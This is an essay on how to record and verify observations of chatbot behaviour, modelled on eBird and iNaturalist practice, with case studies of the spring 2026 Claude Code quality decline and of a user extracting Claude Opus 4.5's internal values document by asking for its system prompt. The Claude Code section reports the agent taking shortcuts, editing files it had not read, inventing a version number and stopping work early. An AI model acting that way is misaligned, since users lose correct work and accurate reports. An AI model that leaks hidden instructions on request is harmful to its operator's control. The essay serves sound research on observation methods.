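In *Is this machine playing?*, a study at MIT, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) fixed the observation effort beforehand. They gave Claude Code control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They called the resulting agent Eko and gave it no task. Thirteen copies started from the same state, with the same version of the software and of the model, Claude Opus 4.7, and each ran for 30 hours. The researchers saved the state of the island throughout, the full transcripts, and the notes each agent kept for itself.

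The agents built towers, laid out patterns and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Eight of the thirteen reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point. Because every run had the same length and the researchers reported all thirteen, 8 out of 13 is a real rate, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to more than four fifths. The first ascents came between hour 2 and hour 30, so a shorter study would have found a lower rate. Someone who saw only a video of one agent on the Spire could not have worked out the rate or how it depended on the length of the runs.

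Cloos and colleagues also matched effort when they compared models. They had run two smaller Claude models for only 10 hours, so they used only the first 10 hours of the 30-hour Opus runs when they scored how playful each model's behavior was. Opus still scored about five times as high as Haiku, the smallest model. Matching by hours is imperfect because a faster model can do more in an hour, but it is much better than comparing 30 hours with 10.

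Longer sessions also changed the agents' behavior. After a few hours without a reset, the agents became less active and often got stuck in idle loops, so the researchers restarted the session every hour and let the agents keep their notes. A rate from the first hour may therefore not apply to the fifth. For this reason, a chatbot report should include the turn at which the behavior appeared as well as the total number of turns.

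The agents had some direction. One file described Eko as curious and easily bored, and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The researchers published this wording. They also ran five more agents with shorter instructions and no personality file, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is decent evidence that the file did not create the behavior, although five runs could miss a moderate effect, and these agents still received the messages to continue.

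### When steering is the effort

Many enthusiasts try to draw out a behavior by rewording prompts, regenerating answers and following the most promising reply. Their skill varies, and their steering may be the main reason the behavior appeared.

*Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes an early case in which an enthusiast known as Janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3 and then built Loom, a program for exploring the different ways a text could continue. A post about Loom, which *Multiverse Writing* quotes, explains that the game AI Dungeon let players retry a passage but saved only one version. Loom keeps the branches. This is convenient for writers, and it also preserves the rejected answers that a reader would need to judge how much selection took place.

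In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, the blogger Gwern tries to measure this kind of work for an AI-generated picture in bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Picking the best of four images is worth at most 2 bits, so five to ten rounds add at most 20. The prompt adds at most 20 more, and with style settings and edits the total is under 65. Gwern notes that these are upper limits because many of the choices were predictable.

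The same calculation applies to conversations. If an observer picks one of four answers at each turn, a given kind of answer becomes at most four times as likely. Over ten turns, the limit is 4^10, or about a million. A transcript with ten such choices might show something the chatbot would do in one conversation in a million without selection. It might also show something quite common, and readers can't tell which from the transcript.

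Such a transcript still proves that the behavior is possible, which may be what a safety tester wants to know. But *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) warns that a search for the most effective prompt can turn up behavior too rare to occur in practice. The search can also miss behavior that does occur, if the tester looks in the wrong place. Observers who steer a chatbot should therefore claim only that someone can get it to behave a certain way, and leave estimates of how often it does so to observers who don't steer.

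Some enthusiasts already disclose how they steered a model's output. The introduction to *Language Ex Machina*, an essay by the OpenAI model code-davinci-002, gives the opening prompt and says that a person selected passages using Loom and made small edits. This warns readers that the text was selected, but they would also need the number of rejected branches to calculate how selective the person was.

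A good effort statement can be short, as in this invented example: "I was looking for complaints about the task. I tried six opening prompts and dropped five. I then held 40 new conversations with the sixth, each 20 turns long, with no regenerated answers. I had decided on 40 beforehand. The chatbot complained in two, at turns 12 and 17." From this, a reader can estimate a complaint rate of 5% for that prompt, with a plausible range from under 1% to about 17%. The observer was right to start a new count after choosing the prompt. The trial that made the sixth prompt look promising probably included a complaint, and counting it would have inflated the rate, just as starting a bird list because an eagle has appeared inflates the rate of eagle sightings.

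## Evidence and circumstances: what has to accompany a report

When an observer reports that a chatbot complained in two of 40 conversations, readers know how many conversations the observer checked, but they still have to trust the observer that the two remarks were complaints. Biologists handle this problem with vouchers, which are evidence that other people can examine. A voucher used to be a dead specimen in a museum, but now it is usually a photograph or a sound recording. Someone who wasn't there can use it to identify the organism again and disagree with the person who found it.

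A voucher may also show something its collector didn't recognize. loarie's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), a page of posts from iNaturalist's blog, reports on an orchid that David Alejandro Sánchez Gómez photographed in the Colombian highlands in 2019 as an undergraduate. Another iNaturalist user suggested that they describe the plant as a new species. At least seven other people had posted photographs of the same orchid. The photographs raised the possibility of a new species, but Sánchez Gómez and an orchid specialist, Yudy Gallego, still had to go back, collect a few flowers and dissect them in a laboratory.

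### What makes an iNaturalist record "research grade"

eBird accepts an ordinary robin on the birder's word. iNaturalist users normally upload a photograph or recording, and other users then help to identify the organism. Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues, in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data*, explain what a record needs to reach "research grade", the level at which iNaturalist passes openly licensed records on to the main international database of species records. It must have a date and a location, and the organism must be wild. At least two people must have suggested an identification, and more than two thirds of them must agree on the species. Two out of two is enough, and so is three out of four, but two out of three is not. An expert's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

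A record's date, its location and whether the organism was wild are part of its provenance, the circumstances people need to know to interpret it. These can be harder to check than the species. During an accuracy test in 2024, one volunteer spent as long on a single giraffe in Bakersfield, California, as on all the other records in a batch of about fifty. Nobody doubted that it was a giraffe, but the sun in the picture was too high for the stated time of 7:22 p.m., and the volunteer couldn't find a zoo or farm nearby that kept giraffes. A chatbot that complains because its user told it to is a bit like a giraffe in a zoo. The report is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot complains without being told to.

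iNaturalist has run several of these tests. Its staff draw a random sample of records, 10,000 in the recent rounds, and ask experienced users to identify the organisms again. To qualify as a checker for a species, a user must have been the first to suggest it on at least three records from that country, with other users later agreeing.

In the December 2025 test, the checkers confirmed about 5,000 research-grade records, or 91%. They found 76, or about 1%, to be wrong or identified too precisely. The other 8% were "uncertain", mostly because no qualified checker reached them in time. In iNaturalist's *Observation Accuracy Experiment v0.4 is Underway* (2024), 95% of the records were correct. The drop probably doesn't mean the records got worse, since the share of wrong ones stayed at about 1% and iNaturalist contacted about a thousand fewer checkers in 2025. About 1.5% of research-grade records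 are wrong if the uncertain ones are like the rest, and nearly 10% if all the uncertain ones are wrong.

The true error rate may be a little higher than the tests suggest, because the checking was not fully independent. In 2024 some checkers received records they had already identified, and iNaturalist told them to skip those if they stood by their earlier answer.

Accuracy also varies widely around that average. iNaturalist pooled its tests, which by then covered more than 18,600 research-grade records, and estimated that only 76% of its research-grade records of rare North American insects were correct. That estimate comes from 74 records, so the true figure could plausibly be between 64% and 85%. A chatbot project would probably see similar variation, with volunteers agreeing much more easily about a plain refusal than about a strange remark few of them had seen before.

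Keeping the evidence also lets people correct old mistakes. After another test in early 2026, users on iNaturalist's forum discussed why recent records seemed to score worse than old ones. One suggestion in *Accuracy Experiment* was that people have had longer to find and fix errors in the old records.

### Screenshots, links, transcripts and logs

A chatbot's behavior is mostly text, so it should be easy to preserve, but it is also easy to alter. The words on the screen are also only part of what the model received. Observers can offer four common kinds of evidence. One is an API log, which comes from the interface programs use to send requests to a model.

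| Evidence | How easily can someone fake it? | How much context does it keep? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Very easily; anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking the picture | Usually a few turns and no settings |
| Shared link | With difficulty, because the company hosts the page | The visible conversation, but usually not the user's custom instructions, the chatbot's memory or the system prompt |
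| Full transcript | Easily, because it is a text file | Every visible turn, plus any settings the observer adds |
| API log | The file is easy to edit, but other people can send the same request and compare the answers | The whole request, including the observer's instructions, the model's name and the settings |

A shared link is harder to forge than the other three, but it can still mislead. The user's custom instructions might tell the chatbot to complain about every task, and a reader who followed the link would see the complaints but not the instructions. Links also stop working when the user or the company deletes the conversation. An observer should save the text as well, and report any custom instructions and whether memory was on.

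An API log is more useful to a researcher because its requests can be rerun. If an observer correctly claims that a request leads to a complaint 10% of the time, someone who sends it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one complaint. Fifty answers without a complaint would be a good reason to doubt the claim, and if five contained complaints, it would no longer matter whether the original file was genuine. Rare behaviors are harder to check. If a behavior occurs once in a thousand tries, a researcher would need about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Reruns also work only while the company keeps the same model available.

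People may be unwilling to publish a long private conversation. iNaturalist has a similar problem with threatened species, because poachers could use the locations. For these species, the public map shows a random point within a grid cell that covers about 500 square kilometers at the equator. Observers can share the true location with the organizers of a project they trust. A chatbot project could likewise publish the behavior and the settings but show the conversation only to its reviewers. A restricted transcript is much better than none, although fewer people could check the evidence.

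### FLARE-AI and the forms that already exist

Someone who finds a fault in an AI system has few good ways to report it. People either email the company privately or post the fault on social media, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), which describes an early template for a standard report. Several of the researchers behind that template have since built a working form, described in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They began by comparing 12 existing reporting systems run by AI companies, security agencies and databases of AI incidents.

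The 12 reporting systems had little in common. OpenAI's security form had 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems, had 53. Only three let people report anonymously. Most asked only for the model's name or left other details about the AI system to an open text box.

Companies need more than a chatbot's name to fix a fault. Even a single version of Claude can run with or without extended reasoning, and people can reach it through a website, the API or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, the version, the means of access and the user's location, which matters because laws differ between places.

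Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, universities and companies that run bug-reporting programs. People who report faults wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted plenty of detail. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. They came across confusing terms and questions without an "unknown" option, and the team fixed both. Without that option, people who don't know which version of a chatbot they used will guess, which makes the data less reliable.

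The finished form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form gives advice on where to report, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The first two answers determine which other questions appear. The form has 17 to 30 fields in total, of which only 6 are required. Users can download the finished report, or send it to several companies, agencies and databases at once in a machine-readable format.

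FLARE-AI's design clearly improves on the forms it surveyed, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI also has no equivalent of a birder's complete checklist. It collects only reports of flaws, so a user who has had 50 uneventful conversations has nothing to submit, and a thousand reports would still be presence-only data.

This is a sensible choice for a system meant to get faults fixed. If a chatbot can leak private data, the company should fix it whether the leak happens in one conversation in ten or one in a million. The form is less suited to the behavior that interests chatbot naturalists. Its designers define a flaw as something that allows a violation of a policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects, and a model's tendency to choose writing stories over other tasks may not violate any policy.

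Sending one report to many places would also create duplicates, and anyone who combined the AI databases would have to merge those duplicates, as researchers do with shared eBird lists. A project that wanted to measure how often a behavior occurs could still use FLARE-AI's questions to describe each sighting, and attach the answers to a checklist that also counted conversations without a sighting.

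### The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 show both the value and the limits of good records for outsiders. From early March, users complained that the program was ignoring instructions, taking shortcuts and making more mistakes. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a research manager at Microsoft who had set the reasoning effort to maximum and still found the program "extremely sloppy". Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was giving them less of it.

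Most of these complaints were casual records, but one was a large audit of saved sessions. Nolan attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. But the copy posted by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, describes the data as the poster's own, so the sessions may have been a colleague's. According to the post, Claude produced the analysis.

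The audit covered 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). It included the sessions that went well, so it could measure change in a way that a collection of complaints could not.

| | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
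| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are large changes, and all three measures moved in the direction users had described. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the percentages imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the third. The user also ran one to three sessions at a time in February, but five to ten or more in March, across ten projects.

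One of the audit's most striking figures is much weaker than it looks. A script that searched for phrases such as "good stopping point" found 173 matches in the 17 days after March 8 and none before. But the user wrote the script because of the decline and added each phrase after Claude had used it, so the lack of earlier matches probably means that nobody was looking for those phrases. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would have given a fair comparison.

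The audit attributed the decline to changes in Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before it acts. Anthropic had started to hide this text from users. The hidden share rose from 1.5% of reasoning blocks on March 5 to all of them by March 12, and the audit noted that users had reported the decline on March 8, when the share passed half. It also argued that the reasoning had become shorter before Anthropic hid it, and estimated that the typical length had fallen by 67% by late February.

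Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and posted the same answer on Hacker News. He said that hiding the model's reasoning changed only the display. Saved sessions no longer contained the reasoning text, and its absence had probably misled the analysis. But he confirmed two other changes. Since February 9, the model had been deciding for itself how long to reason, a feature called adaptive thinking, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium.

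Cherny then asked for examples, and one user sent several session IDs. After reading five transcripts, Cherny reported that effort had been set to high throughout, so the new default could not be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off. Another user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the IDs kept getting bad results. Cherny's finding was a good lead, though he didn't say how many turns without reasoning had been correct.

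On April 23 the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three product changes.

| Change | In effect | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users said Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| A bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
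| New instructions in the system prompt limited the length of its answers | April 16 to April 20 | Scores on one coding evaluation fell by 3% |

All three changes were in the harness. Commenting on Anthropic's account the next day, the programmer Simon Willison also said that the models themselves were not to blame (Willison, 2026).

Users noticed a real decline while Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*. They were also partly right about the cause. Hiding the reasoning was not the cause, but the audit's broader claim that Claude was working with less reasoning was close, because two of the three changes either reduced the reasoning or discarded it.

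Anthropic's explanation doesn't fully account for the audit's findings either. The third change came after the audit had ended, and the second overlapped with only its last week. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the three changes. Adaptive thinking arrived at about the right time and also fits what Cherny saw in the transcripts, but Anthropic does not list it as a cause. The user's switch to many simultaneous sessions came too late to explain the February drop, though the work may have changed in other ways.

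Outsiders can't settle this or tell how much a shortage of computing power influenced Anthropic's decisions. The company says it never deliberately makes its models worse and that it lowered the default effort because long reasoning made the program appear frozen.

### Which circumstances would have helped

The three changes did not affect the API, so a careful skeptic who sent the same prompts to the same model through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed the complaints. Anthropic's own staff did not reproduce the problems at first with their usual tests. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated display change suppressed the idle-session bug in most of the sessions they tried. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked like ordinary grumbling.

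A useful report in this case needed the product, its version number, the model and the effort setting. For the bug, it also needed the time since the user's previous message, which few people would have thought to record. A session log records this automatically. Observers should save the whole log where they can, instead of only filling in a form, because nobody knows in advance which circumstances will matter.

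An earlier incident shows why a project can't assume that the harness is always to blame. In *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident report, Anthropic confirmed two bugs that had made some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 worse in August and September 2025. That time, the affected services included the API. In both incidents, Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it find the faults.

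The session numbers that users sent to Cherny are the closest thing to a museum's catalog numbers. An Anthropic employee can use one to open the original conversation and see details that the user can't, such as which turns had no reasoning. A user would find this record very hard to forge. But only Anthropic can look at it, so outsiders have to trust the company's reading of evidence about its own product.

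Reports would also be more useful if they kept the observation separate from the explanation. A birder's note of "gray back, yellow legs" is useful even if the birder misidentified the gull. Similarly, "it edited eleven files without reading them" is useful even if the reporter's theory about the chatbot's hidden reasoning is wrong.

Janus, the enthusiast who built Loom, made a similar mistake in 2022. Janus's LessWrong post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described how an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, kept giving nearly the same answer to open-ended questions that the original GPT-3 answered in many different ways. Janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. OpenAI had actually trained the model to imitate examples, some written by people and some chosen from models' own highly rated answers.

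Janus corrected the post. The observation itself held up, because other users could try the same prompts and OpenAI's interface showed each token's probability. But prompting alone could not have revealed how OpenAI had trained the model, so Janus needed that information from the company.

### What outsiders cannot record

People can use closed models, such as Claude and the ones behind ChatGPT, only through the company's own service. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines which conclusions researchers can safely draw from such models. A closed model is good enough to prove that a behavior can happen, but much less suitable for measuring how often it happens, comparing two models or explaining the cause.

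Users can't be sure which version of ChatGPT they are using, because OpenAI changes it regularly and has not always announced the changes. In one test that asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether a number is prime, scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same model. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 part of the test.

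The user also can't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the hidden software around it. Filters may change an answer after the model has written it, and a chatbot may search the web or draw on earlier conversations. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it.

| Circumstance | Closed model in a chat app | Closed model through the API | Open-weight model on one's own computer |
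|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Often only a name | A version label that the user has to trust | Yes, from the saved files |
| System prompt | Rarely in full | The user's own instructions | Yes |
| Filters and other added software | No | No | Yes, because the user chooses it |
| Probability of each token | No | For some models, in part | Yes |
| Same model available in five years | No guarantee | No guarantee | Yes, if someone keeps a copy |

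With the token probabilities, an observer can calculate the chance of an exact wording without rerunning the conversation a hundred times. Suppose a model begins a complaint with three tokens whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, each calculated given the conversation and the tokens before it. The chance of that exact opening is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 12%. The model could word a complaint in many other ways, so 12% is only a minimum for complaints in general, and estimating the full rate would still require reruns.

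Even when a model's weights are open, developers can replace or withdraw the files, and small differences in hardware and software can alter the answers. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded a model, to keep a copy if they can, and to publish the code they ran. Janus could not have learned from open weights alone how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002. To explain the Claude Code complaints, outsiders would also have needed a copy of the product around the model, because that is where Anthropic found the faults.

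Enthusiasts will also want to keep studying closed models, because hundreds of millions of people use them. Companies could make this much easier by letting users choose an exact version and promising to keep old versions available for some years. Michaelov and colleagues know of no company that does both and lets outsiders verify it. In the meantime, they recommend that researchers report the approximate version and the date of each test, so that later readers at least know when not to expect the same behavior.

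## Automatic filters and expert review

A saved transcript or photograph lets other people check a report, but people can't check every report in a large project. eBird's software flags the few percent that look unusual, and volunteer experts review those. A chatbot project could divide the work the same way. Reviewers who doubt a report could also often run the prompt again, an option birders lack.

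### An early flycatcher in Vermont

The Vermont Center for Ecostudies' *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations* gives the example of a birder who reports an Eastern Wood-Pewee, a small flycatcher, in the last week of March, before pewees normally return. The species isn't on the app's default list, so the birder searches for it and adds it. The app then prompts the birder for details.

The request comes from the regional filter, a table in which local volunteers have entered the highest count they expect for each species on each date. A filter usually covers one county or a few. In Windsor County, Vermont, the limit for the Varied Thrush, a western bird, is zero all year, and the limit for the Veery, a common thrush, is nine in the breeding season. eBird flags a record if the species is rare in the region, out of season (as the pewee is here), or more numerous than the limit.

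The birder can still submit the list, and the rest of it becomes public at once. The pewee record joins a regional queue and stays off eBird's public maps until a volunteer reviewer has judged it, although other birders may already have gone looking for the bird after an automatic alert. A reviewer can deal with a well-documented record in a few seconds. If the record lacks detail, the reviewer emails the birder, usually starting from a template, to ask what they saw or heard and how they ruled out similar species. In Vermont, a record becomes "unconfirmed" if the birder doesn't answer within 14 days, unless the reviewer writes again.

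An accepted record goes into the public data, while an unconfirmed one remains visible only to the person who reported it, who can add evidence later. Reviewers can't change or delete anyone's records.

A reviewer can be wrong to accept a record or to leave it unconfirmed. In the Vermont example, the birder attaches a short recording that sounds like a pewee, and the reviewer accepts it, but the singer is a starling imitating a pewee. In a second version, the pewee is real, but the birder writes only "I know what I saw!" and the reviewer leaves the record unconfirmed.

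Reviewers ask for more evidence when a bird is rarer because reports of rare birds are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that one in 10,000 lists from late March includes a real pewee, and one in 1,000 includes a starling that the birder mistook for a pewee. Only one in eleven of the March pewee reports would then be right. If a fifth of June lists include a real pewee and birders mistake starlings for pewees just as often, more than 99% of the June reports would be right. A description of a few words might therefore be enough for a June report, but it would be far too little for one in March.

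Volunteers keep revising the filters, in some regions every week. After each revision, eBird runs all the region's old records through the new filter, so a birder may get an email about a sighting from years ago. Vermont's reviewers sometimes tighten limits before events that attract beginners, who often report the uncommon Red-headed Woodpecker when they have seen the common Red-bellied Woodpecker.

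Expert review takes a lot of volunteer time. Kelling (2018), in *Improving Data Quality in eBird*, reported that more than 1,300 reviewers had examined almost 23 million observations since 2002, which took more than 190,000 hours. That is about 30 seconds per observation. The reviewers were validating 57% of the records they evaluated. The other 43% included some correct records that failed because they were poorly described.

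### An experiment with learned filters

In May 2011, eBird received more than 3 million observations, and its reviewers were struggling to keep up. In *Emergent Filters*, Kelling, Yu and colleagues tested whether software could learn filter limits from old records and decide whose unusual sightings to trust. They used about 73,000 observations from Jefferson County, New York, where a local expert had already written a filter.

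First, they calculated how often each species appeared on lists in the week around each day of the year, and flagged a sighting if the species appeared on fewer than 5% of those lists. This produced more than 3,000 flags, compared with 750 from the expert's filter, so on its own the method would have greatly increased the reviewers' workload.

They then added a statistical model that rated each observer's expertise as high or low. eBird staff had labeled 100 experts and 208 novices by hand, and the model learned to tell them apart from the number of lists they had submitted, the number of species they had reported and how many of their records reviewers had rejected. It also used their reports of five easy species, such as the American Robin, and five difficult ones, such as the Willow Flycatcher. The model rated 10 of the 36 observers tested from Jefferson County as high in expertise. The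 software accepted unusual sightings from those 10 and sent everyone else's to review.

With both steps, reviewers had about as many records to check as under the expert's filter, but the flags pointed to subtler mistakes. The American Tree Sparrow and the Chipping Sparrow look alike and both visit feeders. Observers with low ratings reported tree sparrows earlier in the fall than observers with high ratings did, which suggests that some of the low-rated observers had misidentified Chipping Sparrows. The expert's filter would have let most such records through because neither bird is rare.

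The result is promising, but Kelling and colleagues didn't know for certain which of the flagged reports were correct, so they couldn't calculate how many errors each method caught. Several people known to be very good at identifying birds received low ratings, partly because the model also gave higher ratings to people who used eBird heavily. The researchers warned against automatically accepting every report from one class of users, and pointed out that an expert at home may be much less expert elsewhere.

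### How national committees vote

One reviewer can decide whether a pewee reported unusually early in the season goes on eBird's map, but a committee usually votes on reports of species that are very rare nationally.

In Britain, the British Birds Rarities Committee judges these records. It has 10 voting members, according to BTO's *Rare & scarce birds*. Counties and bird observatories elect them, and they normally retire after 10 years. A record of a species new to Britain then goes to a committee of the British Ornithologists' Union (BOU), which keeps the official list of British birds. This second committee checks the identification again but spends most of its effort on determining whether the bird arrived naturally or escaped from captivity.

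The BOU's committee sometimes disagrees with the rarities committee. According to the *Report on rare birds in Great Britain in 2023*, the rarities committee accepted a record of a Trindade Petrel, a seabird, after two long rounds of voting. The BOU's committee did not accept the identification, and the record went back for another vote.

The California Bird Records Committee's *Bylaws*, revised in 2026, set out the voting in detail. The committee has at least nine voting members, and with nine the rules for identification work like this:

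| Votes against the identification | Result in the first three rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Accepted |
| 2 to 4 | Another round, with everyone's votes and comments attached |
| 5 or more | Not accepted |

If three rounds don't settle a record, the members discuss it at a meeting and take a final vote, in which two votes against are enough to reject it. Nobody may abstain. Members shouldn't try to persuade one another before voting in the first round, so that the first count reflects each member's own judgment of the evidence. They can discuss the record freely in later rounds.

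The committee can also reopen old decisions. It removes an accepted record if a simple majority agrees to review it and a majority then votes against it. It accepts a previously rejected record only if someone produces substantial new evidence and at least eight of the nine members then accept the identification. The BOU's committee reopens a rejected species only when new evidence appears or, for birds that may have escaped from captivity, at a review every five years. It recently admitted the Falcated Duck and Ross's Goose after such reviews, but has repeatedly left out the Mugimaki Flycatcher because the one bird in question probably escaped.

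In Scotland, overturning an accepted record takes a vote of at least 5 to 2, and SOC's *Reviewing old records* adds that a lack of surviving information is not a sufficient reason to do so. Northern Ireland's committee, the NIRBC, stresses that when it doesn't accept a record, this is usually because the evidence was too weak, not because the observer was mistaken.

### What filters and reviewers miss

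A filter can't catch a mistake that looks normal. If a birder reports three Veeries in June that were really other thrushes, the count is within the limit and no reviewer sees it. eBird partly makes up for this by letting anyone who submitted at least 100 complete checklists in the previous year flag misidentified photographs and recordings. However, most records have no photograph or recording to check.

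A second check after automatic filtering can help when the data matter enough. Anich (2023), in *Data vetting is finished! All 2.8 MILLION observations have been checked*, describes how a team cleaned the records for an atlas of breeding birds in Wisconsin. eBird's filters had already caught many of the misidentified species. The team then used charts and maps to look for outliers, mostly in the codes that describe breeding behavior, and closely examined species that observers had recorded only once or twice in an area. Many records that seemed unlikely had good supporting notes.

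The filter flags every real novelty, and the reviewer starts out skeptical of it. The same local experts often write the filter and judge the flagged records, so a wrong belief about when pewees arrive can affect a record twice. If reviewers leave all the early pewees unconfirmed, the public data will show none, and the filter's limit of zero will seem correct.

Learning the limits from data doesn't remove this problem. In Jefferson County, Chipping Sparrows stop singing and molt into duller feathers after July. They are still there, but birders report them less, so a filter built from birders' reports treats them as more unusual than they are. The local expert's filter matched the birds' actual presence more closely.

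The Cornell Lab's handbook lets reviewers ask less of observers they know to be reliable when the bird is only slightly rare. This saves time and is probably right in most cases, but the Vermont Center for Ecostudies acknowledges that people sometimes argue over who gets this treatment.

### A filter for chatbot reports

A chatbot filter would need a baseline rate for each behavior, model version and setting, in place of a limit for each species, place and date. Even a small version change can shift the baseline a great deal. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) tested which notes from an earlier AI agent a Claude model would choose to verify. With one wording of the notes, Claude Fable 5 named the target note in all 40 runs, while Fable 5.1 named it in 17 of 40. A filter that used Fable 5's baseline for Fable 5.1 would have flagged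 the newer model's normal behavior as anomalous.

The project could get baselines most quickly by running a standard set of conversations with each new model. These would be somewhat artificial, and a model might behave differently if it detected signs of a test. Volunteers' complete checklists would reflect real use, but they would take weeks to accumulate, and by then the company might have replaced the model. Companies have far more data, but outsiders couldn't check their figures. A project should probably start with its own test conversations and revise the limits as checklists come in, much as eBird's volunteers revise theirs.

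A thousand conversations would be enough to estimate a true rate of 2% to within about one percentage point. The project could use the same thousand to measure every behavior on its list, but it would need a new thousand for each combination of model version and setting. Five versions in four settings would take 20,000 conversations, which software could run unattended.

The filter for one behavior, a complaint about the task that the user didn't ask for, might look like this. The figures are invented.

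| Model A's setting | Baseline rate | Flag a list of 50 conversations if it has more than |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2% | 3 complaints |
| Instructions that invite objections | 20% | 16 complaints |
| Translation only | None in 1,000 conversations | 0 complaints |

Each of the first two limits is the lowest value that an accurate list would exceed by chance less than 2% of the time. The third, like the limit for the Varied Thrush, sends every sighting to a reviewer.

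A flag would mean only that someone should review the report. Four complaints in 50 ordinary chats could come from a forgotten custom instruction, bad luck or a real change in the model. If ten observers exceeded the limit in the same week, the company would probably have changed something. A filter like this might have drawn attention to the decline in Claude Code in spring 2026 while complaints about it still looked like ordinary grumbling.

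Like eBird's filter, the chatbot filter would miss errors that produce plausible numbers. An observer who mistakes two jokes for complaints would report 2 in 50, well within the limit. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the reports that the filter passes.

### Running the prompt again

Even with the full transcript and settings, a reviewer needs as many tries as the original observer to catch a rare behavior. If the behavior occurs 2% of the time, the reviewer needs 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once and 228 for a 99% chance. If it never appears in 149 reruns, the claimed 2% rate is probably wrong, at least under those conditions. Estimating a rate near 2% to within one percentage point would take about 750 reruns.

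Repeating a test can be affordable for a volunteer. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), one person repeated eight experiments from another paper, mostly with new materials, for $83.38 in API calls. Reviewers should expect small differences even when they use the same setup. In the one experiment that used the original setup, a small Qwen model's starting score on a math test was 6.7%, compared with 7.9% in the original paper, because of randomness in the model's answers. If a reviewer finds a complaint rate of 1.5% after an observer reported 2%, that difference alone doesn't show that the observer made a mistake.

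Reruns fail when the reviewer can't recreate what the model received. If the chatbot's memory feature supplied details from earlier conversations, the transcript may not contain them. Web pages the chatbot consulted may have changed. Sending the prompt through the API won't reveal a fault in the product built around the model, as the Claude Code complaints showed.

If the reported behavior appeared at turn 40 and a reviewer starts again at turn 1, the new conversation will soon diverge from the original. Restarting from turn 39 with the saved text avoids this, but it costs more because the model has to process the whole conversation every time. The result also applies only to that point in that conversation.

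After a company withdraws a model, nobody can rerun the reported prompts on it. Like a rarities committee judging a bird that has flown away, a reviewer can assess only the evidence that the observer kept.

### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss used repeated sampling to investigate an unusual output from Claude Opus 4.5. On the day Anthropic released the model, he asked it for its system prompt, and several of the answers included a section called "soul_overview" (Willison, 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). Weiss asked for that section and got a document of about 14,000 tokens on the values and character that Anthropic wanted Claude to have.

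Weiss knew that Claude models often invent parts of their system prompts, so the obvious explanation was that the model had made this up too. He regenerated the answer 10 times. The text stayed the same each time, except for one missing remark in parentheses.

The repetition was good evidence because a model that makes up a long text normally words it differently each time. If the model had a 0.1% chance of choosing a different token at each step, it would reproduce all 14,000 tokens less than once in a million tries. The model must have given one token a probability close to 1 at almost every step, as it would with a text it had memorized.

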